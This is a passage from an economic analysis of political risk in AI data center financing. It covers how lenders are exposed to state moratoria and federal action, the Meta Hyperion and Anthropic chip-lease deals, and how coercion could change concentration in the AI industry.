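Shareholders in a lab accept political risk in exchange for a chance at a very large gain. Lenders to a data center can earn at most the agreed interest, so even a small probability that a state blocks the site, or that the federal government ruins its tenant, should matter to them. Lenders now supply much of the money for AI, but in the largest deals other companies have agreed to absorb most of any loss.

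### Where the money comes from

A campus that draws 200 megawatts (MW), as much power as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, costs about $8.2 billion. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) estimates $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for the substations and grid connection, and $5.6 billion for the chips and other equipment. Cloud companies mostly buy the equipment with their own money, while outside lenders often provide 70 to 80% of the cost of the building and its power supply. Debt is therefore concentrated on the long-lived assets. As the rent formula showed, the threat of expropriation raises the required rent most for these assets.

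Hyperscalers used to own much of what they needed, but their spending has outgrown their cash. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $381 billion on plant and equipment in 2025, and forecasters expect about $700 billion in 2026, according to *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026), a client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Amazon may spend as much as $28 billion more than its business brings in. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects outsiders to fund more than half of the $2.9 trillion that hyperscalers' new computing will cost between 2025 and 2028. About $800 billion would be private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks.

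Companies borrow most cheaply by selling bonds in their own name. Oracle sold $18 billion of them in one day in September 2025 to help pay for data centers it is building for OpenAI. The buyers have a claim on the whole company, so a blocked site in one state barely affects them. Other lenders depend on a single project:

| Kind of borrowing | Example | Price | What repays the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
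| Construction loan | Oracle sites in Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico, $56 billion | About 2.5 points above Treasury bonds | Rent, then a new loan after four years |
| Bonds of a special-purpose vehicle | Meta's Hyperion campus, $27 billion | 6.58% | Meta's rent and guarantee |
| High-yield bonds | TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, $3.2 billion | 7.75% | A tenant's rent, backed by Google |
| Loan secured on chips | CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, $7.5 billion | About 11% | Customer contracts and the chips |

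A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) is a separate company set up to own and borrow against one project, so that the debt stays off the sponsor's balance sheet. If the project fails, its lenders can claim the site, the lease and any guarantees, but not the sponsor's other assets. Quinn Emanuel estimates that technology companies moved more than $120 billion of data center spending into SPVs in about 18 months.

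Landlords and lenders can also securitize their leases or loans, pooling many of them and selling investors a share of the payments. Data centers back 61% of the $79 billion in such securities for digital infrastructure. Pooling protects investors against trouble in any one state, because only a few of the leases are there, but not against a federal order that affects every tenant.

### Meta's Hyperion campus

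Meta is building Hyperion, a 2,000 MW campus in Louisiana, for around $30 billion. In October 2025 it sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. The two companies own it through a special purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor, which borrowed $27 billion from lenders including Pimco, BlackRock and Apollo. The debt runs until 2049, and interest on the full amount comes to nearly $1.8 billion a year.

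The $30 billion probably pays for little beyond the buildings and the power supply, which would cost about $26 billion for a campus of this size at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. The computing equipment would cost another $56 billion, and Meta will presumably buy it itself.

Meta is the only tenant. It has taken five leases of four years each, from the planned opening in 2029 until the debt matures. At each renewal, it can give up part or all of the campus. Lenders want twenty years of certain rent, so Meta gave them a residual value guarantee. If it leaves, the SPV sells the space it gave up, and Meta makes up any shortfall against an agreed minimum. For example, if Meta left in 2037, the agreed minimum were $20 billion and the best offer were $12 billion, Meta would pay $8 billion. Quinn Emanuel puts Meta's maximum liability at $28 billion, slightly more than the whole debt.

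With that guarantee, Standard & Poor's rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. The lenders still got an interest rate at least one percentage point higher than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds, which adds over $5 billion in interest. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that Meta accepts this because it records neither the future rent nor the guarantee as a liability, so shareholders keep valuing it like a software company.

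If the federal government stopped Meta from selling its AI models, the lenders to its Hyperion data center would be largely unaffected, because Meta would still owe rent for the rest of the current lease and could pay it from advertising revenue. A state that stopped construction would do them more damage, because the first lease would not have begun. The owners have put in only about a tenth of the cost, so if the half-built campus were worth less than 90% of what had been spent on it, the lenders would lose money unless Meta covered the difference. Meta would have good reason to do so, since it needs the computing capacity and often borrows from the same lenders. It raised another $30 billion in the bond market days after the Hyperion deal closed.

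The public pension plans of New York and Pennsylvania have invested in the Blue Owl fund behind the Hyperion SPV. Both states have made it harder to build data centers within their borders.

### When a state blocks the site

In August 2026, Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* reported that New York had put a temporary moratorium on large new data centers. Pennsylvania and Texas had added regulatory barriers, and legislators in dozens of other states had introduced restrictions, including outright bans. Opposition is often bipartisan, and rising electricity bills strengthen it.

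Measures against new projects differ from Spain's solar cuts, which affected plant owners who had already spent their money. A developer who has paid for only a land option and an engineering study can go to another state, losing mainly time.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimated what that time is worth. They modeled a 100 MW site filled with Nvidia chips that runs for twelve years and has some value left at the end. In the United States, such a site is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. The table gives what the owner would lose from several changes:

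| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Eighteen-month delay | $877 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

The site would earn nearly $200 million a month at first, so a one-year delay postpones about $2.4 billion of sales. The owner loses much less than that because it still gets most of the money later and can usually wait to buy the chips until the building is ready. The estimates are rough. Each month of delay costs about $59 million in the three- and six-month cases but $45 million in the one-year case, for no obvious reason. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put more weight on the trends than on any single figure.

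A developer who sees a one-in-five chance of a one-year block faces an expected loss of about $109 million, or 1% of the site's value. The usual state tax breaks are worth three times as much, so building in a state with hostile politics can make sense if the state keeps the tax breaks. If every state imposed a year's delay, some projects would probably go abroad. The United States would fall to fifth place in the Carnegie ranking of locations, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

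These figures apply if the owner pays for the site out of its own cash flow. If the owner borrows, interest keeps accruing during the delay. An extra year of interest on Hyperion's full debt would use up about 60% of what its owners put in. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that delays can make debt-financed deals collapse.

A four-year construction loan leaves little room for delay. An American site takes about two years to build on average, so the developer normally has two years of rental income to show before it must find a new lender. A one-year block on construction leaves only one year. If banks are nervous about the state by then, the developer may have to accept worse terms or put in more of its own money.

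### Who pays for the grid

States also regulate who pays for the new power lines and substations. In 2025 Ohio's utility commission ordered AEP Ohio to charge new data centers above 25 MW for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to twelve years. Texas passed Senate Bill 6 the same year, which requires the largest new users to help pay for their grid connections and lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency.

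These rules prevent a kind of hold-up in which the developer is the stronger party. If a utility builds a substation for a data center that never opens, its other customers pay for it. A developer that must pay for 85 MW of every 100 it reserves bears that risk itself.

A grid charge gives the utility a fixed claim on the rent, which makes it another creditor alongside the project's lenders. But the charge is known before anyone builds, and the Carnegie figures suggest that developers can afford a large one, since even doubling the electricity price would cost them less than a one-year delay. The charge also weakens the best argument for a moratorium, that households end up paying for the data centers. Lenders may therefore be safer in a state with an expensive grid rule than in one with no rule and angry voters.

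### Nine hundred billion dollars of promises

A government can also hurt a data center's lenders indirectly, by cutting off the income of a lab that rents it. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have usually rented from hyperscalers because they could not have borrowed enough on their own credit to build their own data centers. Blacklisting a lab would therefore hurt its cloud provider first. Amazon has many other customers for the space, but Oracle is more exposed because it has borrowed heavily to build for OpenAI, which has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from it.

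Early reports understated how much Anthropic has promised to spend. Its prospectus of October 26, 2026 left the total blank, so readers added up the parts themselves. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, estimated $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, estimated as much as $750 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated roughly $800 billion. A week later, Anthropic gave its own total as $895.4 billion, as reported by Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A further amendment on November 10 raised it to $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing and related infrastructure.

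Anthropic's compute payments run until 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter sales were $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, which is less than the payments due in those twelve months.

Some suppliers can charge Anthropic for capacity it doesn't use, but most of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic has offered discounts to business customers who commit to a minimum spend for several years. Such commitments would narrow the gap between what Anthropic has committed to pay suppliers and what customers have agreed to buy, and make it harder for a government to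 scare customers away.

If an order like the June export ban lasted for years and halved Anthropic's sales to $34 billion, sales would fall about $72 billion a year short of its commitments, which average about $106 billion a year through 2030. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the share offering, which would cover that gap for less than two years even if the company paid no salaries. This scenario is harsh, since the actual ban lasted less than a month and Anthropic could probably pass on some of its capacity to others. Amodei has said that the company plans its purchases around a pessimistic forecast, close to the worst tenth of outcomes. That may not leave enough room for a political shock if the forecast doesn't include one.

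Anthropic could keep more freedom by renting computers for short periods, but this costs much more. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, a main reason for its operating loss of $567 million. Long contracts are cheaper because Anthropic, rather than the supplier, carries the risk that it won't need the machines.

### Anthropic's chip lease

In 2026 a special-purpose vehicle sponsored by the investment firm Apollo borrowed roughly $35 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps design the chips, guaranteed up to $29 billion of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or sell the equipment to reduce its loss. Cape Fear Advisors reconstructed the deal from the other companies' published accounts in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.

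According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the debt was to consist of about $31 billion of senior notes, which the SPV repays first, and $4.5 billion of junior notes. Owners put in roughly $800 million. If Anthropic defaulted early and the chips sold for $14 billion, the senior lenders would collect that plus $17 billion from Broadcom, while the junior lenders and the owners would lose everything. The senior lenders would lose money only if the chips sold for less than about $2 billion. They are therefore relying mainly on Broadcom's credit, and Broadcom's shareholders bear most of the risk that the US government cripples Anthropic.

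Broadcom took on more of that risk by separately agreeing to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward a five-year chip lease costing $125.2 billion, though it may bring in a partner to provide the money. Broadcom accepts notes for part of the rent instead of lending cash, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% for notes issued during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. After five years, $1 billion borrowed at 9% would grow to $1.56 billion, and at 13% to $1.90 billion.

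Under these terms, a government order that temporarily cut Anthropic's sales could also reduce its financing in the same months, even if every lender thought the order unlawful. If Anthropic misses certain payments, a large part of its chip lease can fall due at once, and Anthropic may no longer be able to use Broadcom's loan to pay what it owes, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets.

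The chips were reportedly going to sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, so the same deal is exposed both to state restrictions and to federal pressure on Anthropic. Compared with Hyperion, the losses would fall on different people:

| Event | Hyperion | Anthropic's chip lease |
|---|---|---|
| A state stops the site | The owners first, then the lenders unless Meta steps in | Probably Anthropic, which would have to find the chips another home |
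| The government bars the tenant from selling its models | Meta, which can pay its rent from advertising | The owners and junior lenders, then Broadcom |
| Chips lose value | Meta, which probably buys its own | Nobody while Anthropic pays; after a default, the owners, junior lenders and Broadcom |

### What lenders' protections leave open

Lenders combine several protections, and each one leaves them exposed to something:

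| Protection | How it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change-of-law clause | The tenant pays the cost of a new rule, or the parties reopen the price | Threats that change no law, and a tenant that cannot pay |
| Termination payment | A tenant that leaves early, or its backer, pays an agreed sum | A payment that turns out too small, or a closure that the contract does not count as the tenant's fault |
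| Parent or supplier guarantee | A stronger company covers the debt | Trouble that hits the guarantor at the same time |
| Letter of credit | A bank pays on demand, up to a fixed amount | Any loss above that amount |
| Shorter loan | The lender can leave or charge more after a few years | A borrower that can't find a new lender |

A change-of-law clause works best against a tax or safety rule that a legislature passes openly, which is the kind of pressure investors should fear least. The clause is harder to apply to an action like Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which rested on no statute. The ban lasted 27 days, and a lender could have spent longer than that arguing over whether it counted as a change of law.

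Borrowers pay for guarantees, which move risk to a company better able to bear it. Google agreed to pay a termination fee or take over the lease if TeraWulf's tenant, a small cloud company called Fluidstack, stopped paying. In return, Google got the right to buy up to 14% of TeraWulf. Ideally, the guarantor's own business is not exposed to the risk it covers. Meta meets that test for trouble in Louisiana. Broadcom is less suited to cover trouble at Anthropic, which it expects to be its largest compute customer in 2027. In that case, Anthropic would stop buying Broadcom's chips just as Broadcom had to pay the lenders.

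Short loans reduce the lender's exposure to expropriation but not the owner's. If the yearly hazard is 3%, the chance of expropriation is 11% during a four-year loan and 45% over twenty years of ownership. When the loan comes due, the owner still has the building and has to find a new lender, perhaps just when the state has become hostile.

### Whether lenders charge for politics

There is hardly any public evidence that lenders charge for political risk. Interest rates on data center debt depend mostly on the financial strength of the company backing the rent, from 6.58% for Meta to about 11% for CoreWeave. Lenders to Meta's Hyperion data center got about one percentage point more than they would have earned on Meta's own bonds. If that whole point compensated them for the risk of an expropriation that destroyed half the debt's value, it would imply a 2% chance of expropriation each year.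 That is an upper limit, because the debt is also more complicated than an ordinary bond and probably harder to sell, which could explain the entire difference.

Anthropic's borrowing doesn't show a political risk premium either. Broadcom's loan agreement took effect on March 31, about a month after Hegseth's ban and five days after Lin suspended it. Its 9% rate is between the rates TeraWulf and CoreWeave paid, as one would expect for a young company without a credit rating, whatever its relations with the Pentagon. The junior notes in the chip lease would be more informative, because their holders bear Anthropic's risk without Broadcom's full protection. But an outsider would still need to compare them with similar notes from a lab without political troubles.

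The lawsuits investors had filed by early 2026 also concerned ordinary business risks. Oracle's bondholders accused it of misleading them in its offering documents, and CoreWeave's shareholders accused it of overstating how much customer demand it could meet.

Part of the price of political risk may not appear in interest rates. TeraWulf gave Google rights to its shares in return for Google's support, and Meta took on its guarantee to keep the rate low. Spreads leave out these costs. But the costs also cover commercial risks, so they don't isolate the price of political risk.

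Greater exposure to market risk could also make a small political risk premium hard to detect. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the beta of listed data center landlords rose from roughly 0.5 to about 1 in recent years. If investors require an extra 5 percentage points a year to hold the whole market, that rise adds 2.5 points to the return they require on these landlords' shares. The estimate uses data up to December 2025, so this year's moratorium cannot have caused the rise.

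### Why investors are calm

Axios reported that investors think better information can resolve local opposition and expect much of it to fade after the November midterm elections. They also note that many states still welcome data centers. One Wall Street executive said investors are financing projects on the expectation of decades of demand, while politicians focus on the next election.

The better reason for calm is that many states are willing to host data centers. One state's moratorium costs developers little as long as they can move a project before they sink money into it, as the Carnegie figures show. That would change if many states acted at once, and they might, because the complaint about electricity bills is much the same everywhere. Axios also suggests that a governor who runs for president could turn a local dispute into a national one.

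The rise in data center share prices is consistent with investors taking politics into account, because a moratorium on new sites protects the owners of existing ones from competition. Van Nieuwerburgh similarly argues that shortages of chips and power could raise the value of data centers that are already running. New York's moratorium may make lenders to finished sites there safer, at least until the state targets existing data centers too.

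The elections took place on November 3, but most state legislatures do not meet again until January, so the bills they take up then will be the first real test of the investors' forecast. Oracle's four-year construction loans come due by early 2030, after another presidential election, and Oracle's partners will then need lenders willing to price that year's political risk.

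## What coercion would do to industry concentration

If lenders start to charge for political risk, some companies will pay much more than others. A hyperscaler can absorb the loss of a blocked site, while a small company that borrowed to build its only data center may not survive it. Companies with political connections can ask for exemptions, and rivals can win the customers of a lab that officials have blacklisted. Political risk could therefore make the AI industry more concentrated. It could also make it less concentrated, because frightened customers look for more suppliers and researchers can leave a lab that the government controls.

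### How concentrated AI is now

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and that all 50 top-ranked models come from the two countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States alone has 54% of the world's compute capacity.

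A few companies own most of what matters in the American share. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the world market for cloud infrastructure, ahead of Alibaba and Tencent. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, gives the usual list of such labs as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI, and notes that they overtake one another within weeks. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic had 54% of the business market for AI coding tools.

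Rising costs would make it harder for smaller labs to compete even without political pressure. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. At that rate, a lab that could just afford one frontier run would need 43 times as much money for another three years later. Greater industry concentration over the next few years therefore wouldn't by itself show that politics was the cause.

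### Deep pockets and many sites

Suppose two companies face a 3% chance each year, at each of their sites, that a state will permanently close it. One company has a single site and borrowed 90% of its cost. The other has twenty sites and built them from its own income. Both lose an average of 3% of their investment a year, so the threat itself costs the large company no less per dollar invested.

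When a site is closed, a large company loses a twentieth of its capacity and carries on, while a small one goes bankrupt and loses money to legal fees, delays and hurried sales. If bankruptcy costs a tenth of the site's value and the annual chance of closure is 3%, the small company's extra burden averages 0.3% a year, or $30 million on a $10 billion site. Meta's Hyperion project borrows at 6.58% and CoreWeave at about 11%, a gap of $440 million a year on the same sum. Part of that gap exists because CoreWeave's loan is secured on chips that age quickly, but political risk would still add little to the advantage that large companies already have.

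Owning many sites may help more when a block is temporary. In the Carnegie estimates, a one-year delay to a 100 MW site costs its owner $543 million and a three-month delay costs $178 million. A company facing a one-year delay might save up to $365 million if it could move the chips to another of its buildings within three months. But it would need a spare building with power, and power is scarce.

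Being large also attracts government demands. European regulators opened telephone networks further to rivals after the incumbents had expanded them, and oil states seized fields when they had the most to gain. A federal order can also apply to all twenty sites at once.

This mechanism is an inference from finance, since interest rates on data center debt do not yet clearly include a premium for political risk. Small builders already rely on the credit of larger companies, as TeraWulf did when it gave Google the right to buy up to 14% of the company in return for Google's backing. If political risk grew, more small companies would need such backing, and the hyperscalers would own part of their competitors.

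### What connections are worth

When officials can help one company and hurt another, knowing the officials is an asset. Its value is hard to measure because a well-connected company may spend most of what it gains on keeping its connections. Fisman (2001), in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, avoided this problem by studying share prices in Indonesia under President Suharto, who ruled for three decades.

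Consultants in Jakarta rated Indonesia's 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 on how much their profits depended on political connections. The groups included 79 listed companies. Six rumors about Suharto's health reached the market between 1995 and 1997, and each time the share prices of the more dependent companies fell further. In July 1996, each extra point on the scale was associated with a further fall of 0.95 percentage points, so a company at the top lost about 3.8 points more than one at the bottom.

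A rumor only makes a president's departure more likely, so these falls understate what the connections were worth. Fisman found that for each additional 1% fall in the whole market, after adjusting for other Asian markets, a company's shares fell an extra 0.28 percentage points for each point on the scale. Investment bankers most often guessed that Suharto's sudden death would cut the market by 20%. In that case, shares would have fallen about 5.8 percentage points more for each point on the scale, or about 23 points more for companies at the top than for those at the bottom. Fisman warns that this calculation is "quite far out of sample".

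The companies that depended on Suharto did not fall more than others in the week after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997, so they were not simply more sensitive to bad news. But over the first months of 1998, as Suharto was losing power, companies' losses were not systematically related to how much they depended on him. That period is hard to interpret because it included a currency collapse, riots and the choice of an ally as his successor.

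According to Brigham Young University, researchers there and at MIT found a similar pattern in Malaysia, where connected companies regained their stock value faster than others after the government imposed restrictions during the same regional crisis. Schabus reports in *Presidential Power and Shareholder Wealth* that U.S. companies with ties to Donald Trump gained more than others around the 2016 election and lost value when they lost the connection.

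### Tariff exemptions

Tariffs let officials hand out favors one company at a time. Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, studied 7,015 requests for exemption from the tariffs on Chinese goods that Trump introduced in 2018. Officials approved 1,022 of them, or 14.6%. They compared the outcomes with donations and lobbying in the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed:

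| One standard deviation more of | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | +3.9 percentage points |
| Donations to Democrats | −3.4 percentage points |
| Lobbying | +2.2 percentage points |

Lobbying might help because it gives officials useful information. The penalty for donating to Democrats is harder to explain that way and looks more like retaliation. An approval raised a company's share price by about 0.55%, which is $51 million in market value for the median firm. Donations are not random, but the results held when Fotak and colleagues left out the industries that gave most.

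They found no such link for the steel and aluminum tariffs of the same year. An inspector general oversaw the Commerce Department's handling of those exemptions, while the China program had no effective oversight. Connections seem to help when officials decide case by case and nobody checks their decisions.

The current tariff on AI chips leaves little room for favoritism among companies building in the United States because it exempts anything imported for use in American data centers, whoever owns them. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, calculates that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 almost untouched by the tariff. Nobody appears to have published a study like Fotak's of the 2025 and 2026 exemptions.

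The exemption may not last. According to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026), the review that could end it was due on July 1 but had not appeared by late August. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) estimates that applying tariffs to data centers would cost about $180 billion a year. A 25% duty on Hsiao's imports would be about $72 billion a year, so the trade association must be counting much more than that.

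Officials have also considered exempting only some companies from new chip tariffs. In February the administration planned to spare firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, depending on how much the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC invested in the United States, according to Reuters' *US plans Big Tech carve-out from next chip tariffs, FT reports* (2026). TSMC would have passed the exemptions on to its American clients (Jacobs, *Trump administration considers linking chip tariff exemptions to TSMC's US investment expansion*). Trump had not yet approved the plan. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described another version, in which companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States would escape a broad tariff (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

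Either version would favor large companies. A 200 MW campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for chips and other equipment. A 25% duty on all of that equipment would add $1.4 billion, or 17%, for a builder without an exemption. Spread over five years at an 8% return, that is about $340 million a year, compared with about $25 million a year in extra bankruptcy costs for a campus of the same size. A selective exemption would therefore concentrate the industry much faster than a general rise in political risk.

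### Owners who can fight back

Stulz (2005), in *The Limits of Financial Globalization*, predicts concentration of another kind, in the ownership of each company. In his model, rulers choose the share s of a company's income that they take. Taking more becomes increasingly costly for them, since voters may remove them or courts may intervene. They pick the s that maximizes

s − ½hs²,

where h measures the constraints on the state (not the hazard rate used earlier). The best choice is s = 1/h. With h at 4, rulers take a quarter of the income, and with h at 20 they take 5%.

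A manager who owns few shares may not resist the state, and can let it take from shareholders in return for favors, or hide the company's affairs from the state and so from shareholders too. A manager with a large stake will fight because he or she loses money personally. Stulz argues that outside investors therefore want the people in charge to own much of the company where the state is likely to take from it, which keeps ownership in few hands.

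International data are consistent with this. By itself, an index of expropriation risk explains 33% of the variation between countries in how much insiders own, compared with 9% for an index of minority shareholders' rights. Poor countries tend to have both high risk and concentrated ownership, so poverty may explain some of this link. Stulz also used a measure of political checks from 1960, which ownership decades later cannot have influenced, and the link mostly survived.

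His theory predicts smaller companies, not a market dominated by a few, because an owner's wealth limits how large the firm can grow. But a frontier lab cannot stay small, and Anthropic instead widened its ownership by selling $81.3 billion of shares to the public during its dispute. Intel would fit the theory better if, as the shareholder suit alleges, its directors made their own jobs safer by accepting the government's terms.

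Stulz also suggests that companies can deter a taking by making their collapse more damaging to the state, for instance with short-term debt or complicated finances. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of spending commitments may unintentionally give it this protection, which a small lab lacks, because a government that crippled Anthropic would also hurt its suppliers.

### When the state singles out one lab

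OpenAI won a Pentagon agreement as Anthropic was expelled, but the department has decided not to depend on a single provider again, which limits what any one rival can gain. The sums were small anyway, since Anthropic's agreement brought in at most about 0.2% of its revenue run rate at the start of June.

Commercial customers mattered far more, and few seem to have left. A court suspended the ban within a month, and a longer one might have driven away many more.

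The effect on concentration depends on which lab the government targets, and blacklisting the market leader can make an industry less concentrated, at least at first. Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of companies' market shares. In a market where the leader has 54%, like Anthropic in coding tools, and two rivals have 23% each (the rivals' shares are invented), the index is 54² + 23² + 23² = 3,974. If officials drive 10 points of the market away from the leader and its rivals split them equally, the index falls to 3,504. If one of the smaller companies loses the 10 points instead, and the other two companies split them equally, the index rises to 4,434.

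In a thought experiment about lasting favoritism, jhallard imagines a government that chooses a willing but lagging lab as its champion and steers chips, grid connections, contracts and visas toward it. Rivals that can't compete with a state-backed company begin to leave, and progress slows because the champion no longer has anyone to compete with. Alternatively, several labs compete to be the most agreeable partner and adjust their safety rules to suit the administration. The closest real case so far is in chips, where the president announced Apple's partnership with Intel after the government had become an Intel shareholder.

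### Customers who hedge

Customers learned from the June 2026 export order that buying the same model through several cloud companies gives no protection. Businesses using Anthropic's two newest models through the major clouds lost them at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to the company that made the models. International access to Fable returned on July 1, after 19 days. A business that would lose $1 million a day without its model, and that expects a 20% chance each year of another ban of that length, should be willing to pay up to $3.8 million a year for a working fallback.

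That fallback could be another American lab, which would spread sales more evenly among the leaders. But an American fallback would not help much against the US government. According to reports that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, other leading developers have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems.

Open-weight models, which anyone with enough computers can download and run, are safer in this respect because no government can switch them off. The strongest in the summer of 2026 was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. In a joint test by British and American government evaluators, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. Open-weight models are therefore a weaker fallback for demanding cyber work, though defenders' routine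 tasks, such as sorting alerts, don't need the best model.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country can run such models on its own computers for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Matching the frontier takes billions, and the cost keeps rising. They compare this to satellite navigation, where Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems because the United States could deny GPS to others in a crisis.

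National projects often replace one form of dependence on the US with another. About 70% of the projects in the index that Woodward and Rogoyski use have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Washington may also restrict Chinese open-weight models, which are a hedge against that dependence. In July, after reports that the administration was considering such limits, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta signed a public statement defending open models. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite that week. A ban would remove some of the closed labs' cheapest competition, so a company harmed by one government restriction can benefit from another.

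Customers clearly have a reason to hedge, and France's president warned publicly that European governments could not build on models that might vanish overnight. It is much less clear how much business has moved.

### What a seizure would obtain

A seized lab would hold its value less well than a seized mine, which still has its ore. The government would get the lab's buildings and chips, but the model will be out of date within months and the staff may leave. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many senior researchers are already rich enough to ignore a pay offer.

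jhallard describes how control could destroy what the government wanted. Officials first get access to an existing model, which rivals overtake within a quarter or so. They then force the lab to retrain a newer one. Researchers stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, and a few essential people resign. The lab falls behind, customers drift away, and the government ends up in charge of a company that is no longer at the frontier. Meta's experience is some evidence that money can't quickly repair such damage, because it hired top researchers from rivals at enormous salaries and still had not caught up when the essay appeared in 2026.

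The essay predicts that a lab in open conflict with its government would lose value with investors and struggle to pay for compute. Anthropic's value instead rose from $380 billion in February to $1.5 trillion in November. The government never took control of Anthropic, so the prediction about staff remains untested.

A government gains less from seizing a lab if the staff can leave, which makes seizure less attractive in Thomas and Worrall's model. But the owners lose just as much if the government seizes the lab anyway. If a government seized a $1 trillion lab and the staff left, it might gain $100 billion while the shareholders lost the full $1 trillion. The staff's ability to leave therefore protects investors only if officials expect the departures before they decide whether to seize the lab.

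The protection that researchers provide may also be temporary. Labs are automating their own research, and AI already writes most of the code at the leading ones. jhallard expects power to shift from hundreds of researchers to a small group of executives, whom governments know how to pressure. A government that waits might then gain control of a lab without ruining it.

Departing staff could make the industry less concentrated by founding new companies, as former OpenAI employees did when they started Anthropic. But training a model cost less then. Researchers would need billions of dollars of compute to do the same today, so many who leave would probably join another large lab.

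### Moving abroad

A company that fears one government can build under another, but it then has two governments to worry about. Let h be the yearly chance of a taking at home, g the same chance in the host country and k the share of the home threat that follows the company abroad. Moving reduces the total risk only if

g < (1 − k)h.

If the annual risk at home, h, is 3% and the share of it that still applies abroad, k, is one half, moving lowers a company's risk only if the host country's own risk is below 1.5% a year. A New York moratorium would not apply in Finland, so k is zero for that threat. A federal export order would still apply to an American company there, so k may be close to one.

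The US government can make legal demands of American data center operators wherever their buildings stand, so a country may not control the data centers on its own soil. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 data center projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total, and found that American companies operated 18% of them by number but 48% by investment value. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share was 56% by value.

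The 48% is a rough estimate. Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator for 36% of the value, and China in particular publishes little. Among projects with a known operator, the American share is 75%. Their data also end in 2024, before the United States agreed to large AI projects with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025.

The Gulf offers cheap energy, quick permits and state money, but building there carries risks too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes Iranian drone strikes on March 1 that damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. A contract with the host country cannot prevent such attacks. The paper also warns that host governments may have legal powers to demand data or alter operations, and that they gain leverage because moving a data center is so expensive. This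 is another example of Vernon's obsolescing bargain. The paper is a plan for further research and does not estimate the risk. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google builds data centers in many countries.

Export licenses give the host government a reason not to seize data centers. A Gulf government that seized an American data center would own chips that become outdated within a few years, and it would need Washington's permission to buy new ones. In Thomas and Worrall's terms, the future supply of chips is a large V. The licenses also tie the owner more closely to US officials. A rule announced in November 2026 restricts chip sales to data centers run by third parties in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licenses for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

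Governments are also beginning to negotiate access abroad with each other. In the same month, the United States agreed to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars of advanced chips (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026)). A hyperscaler can hope to win a place in such a deal, but a small developer that New York turns away will find it much easier to build in another state than abroad.

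## What coercion does to safety commitments

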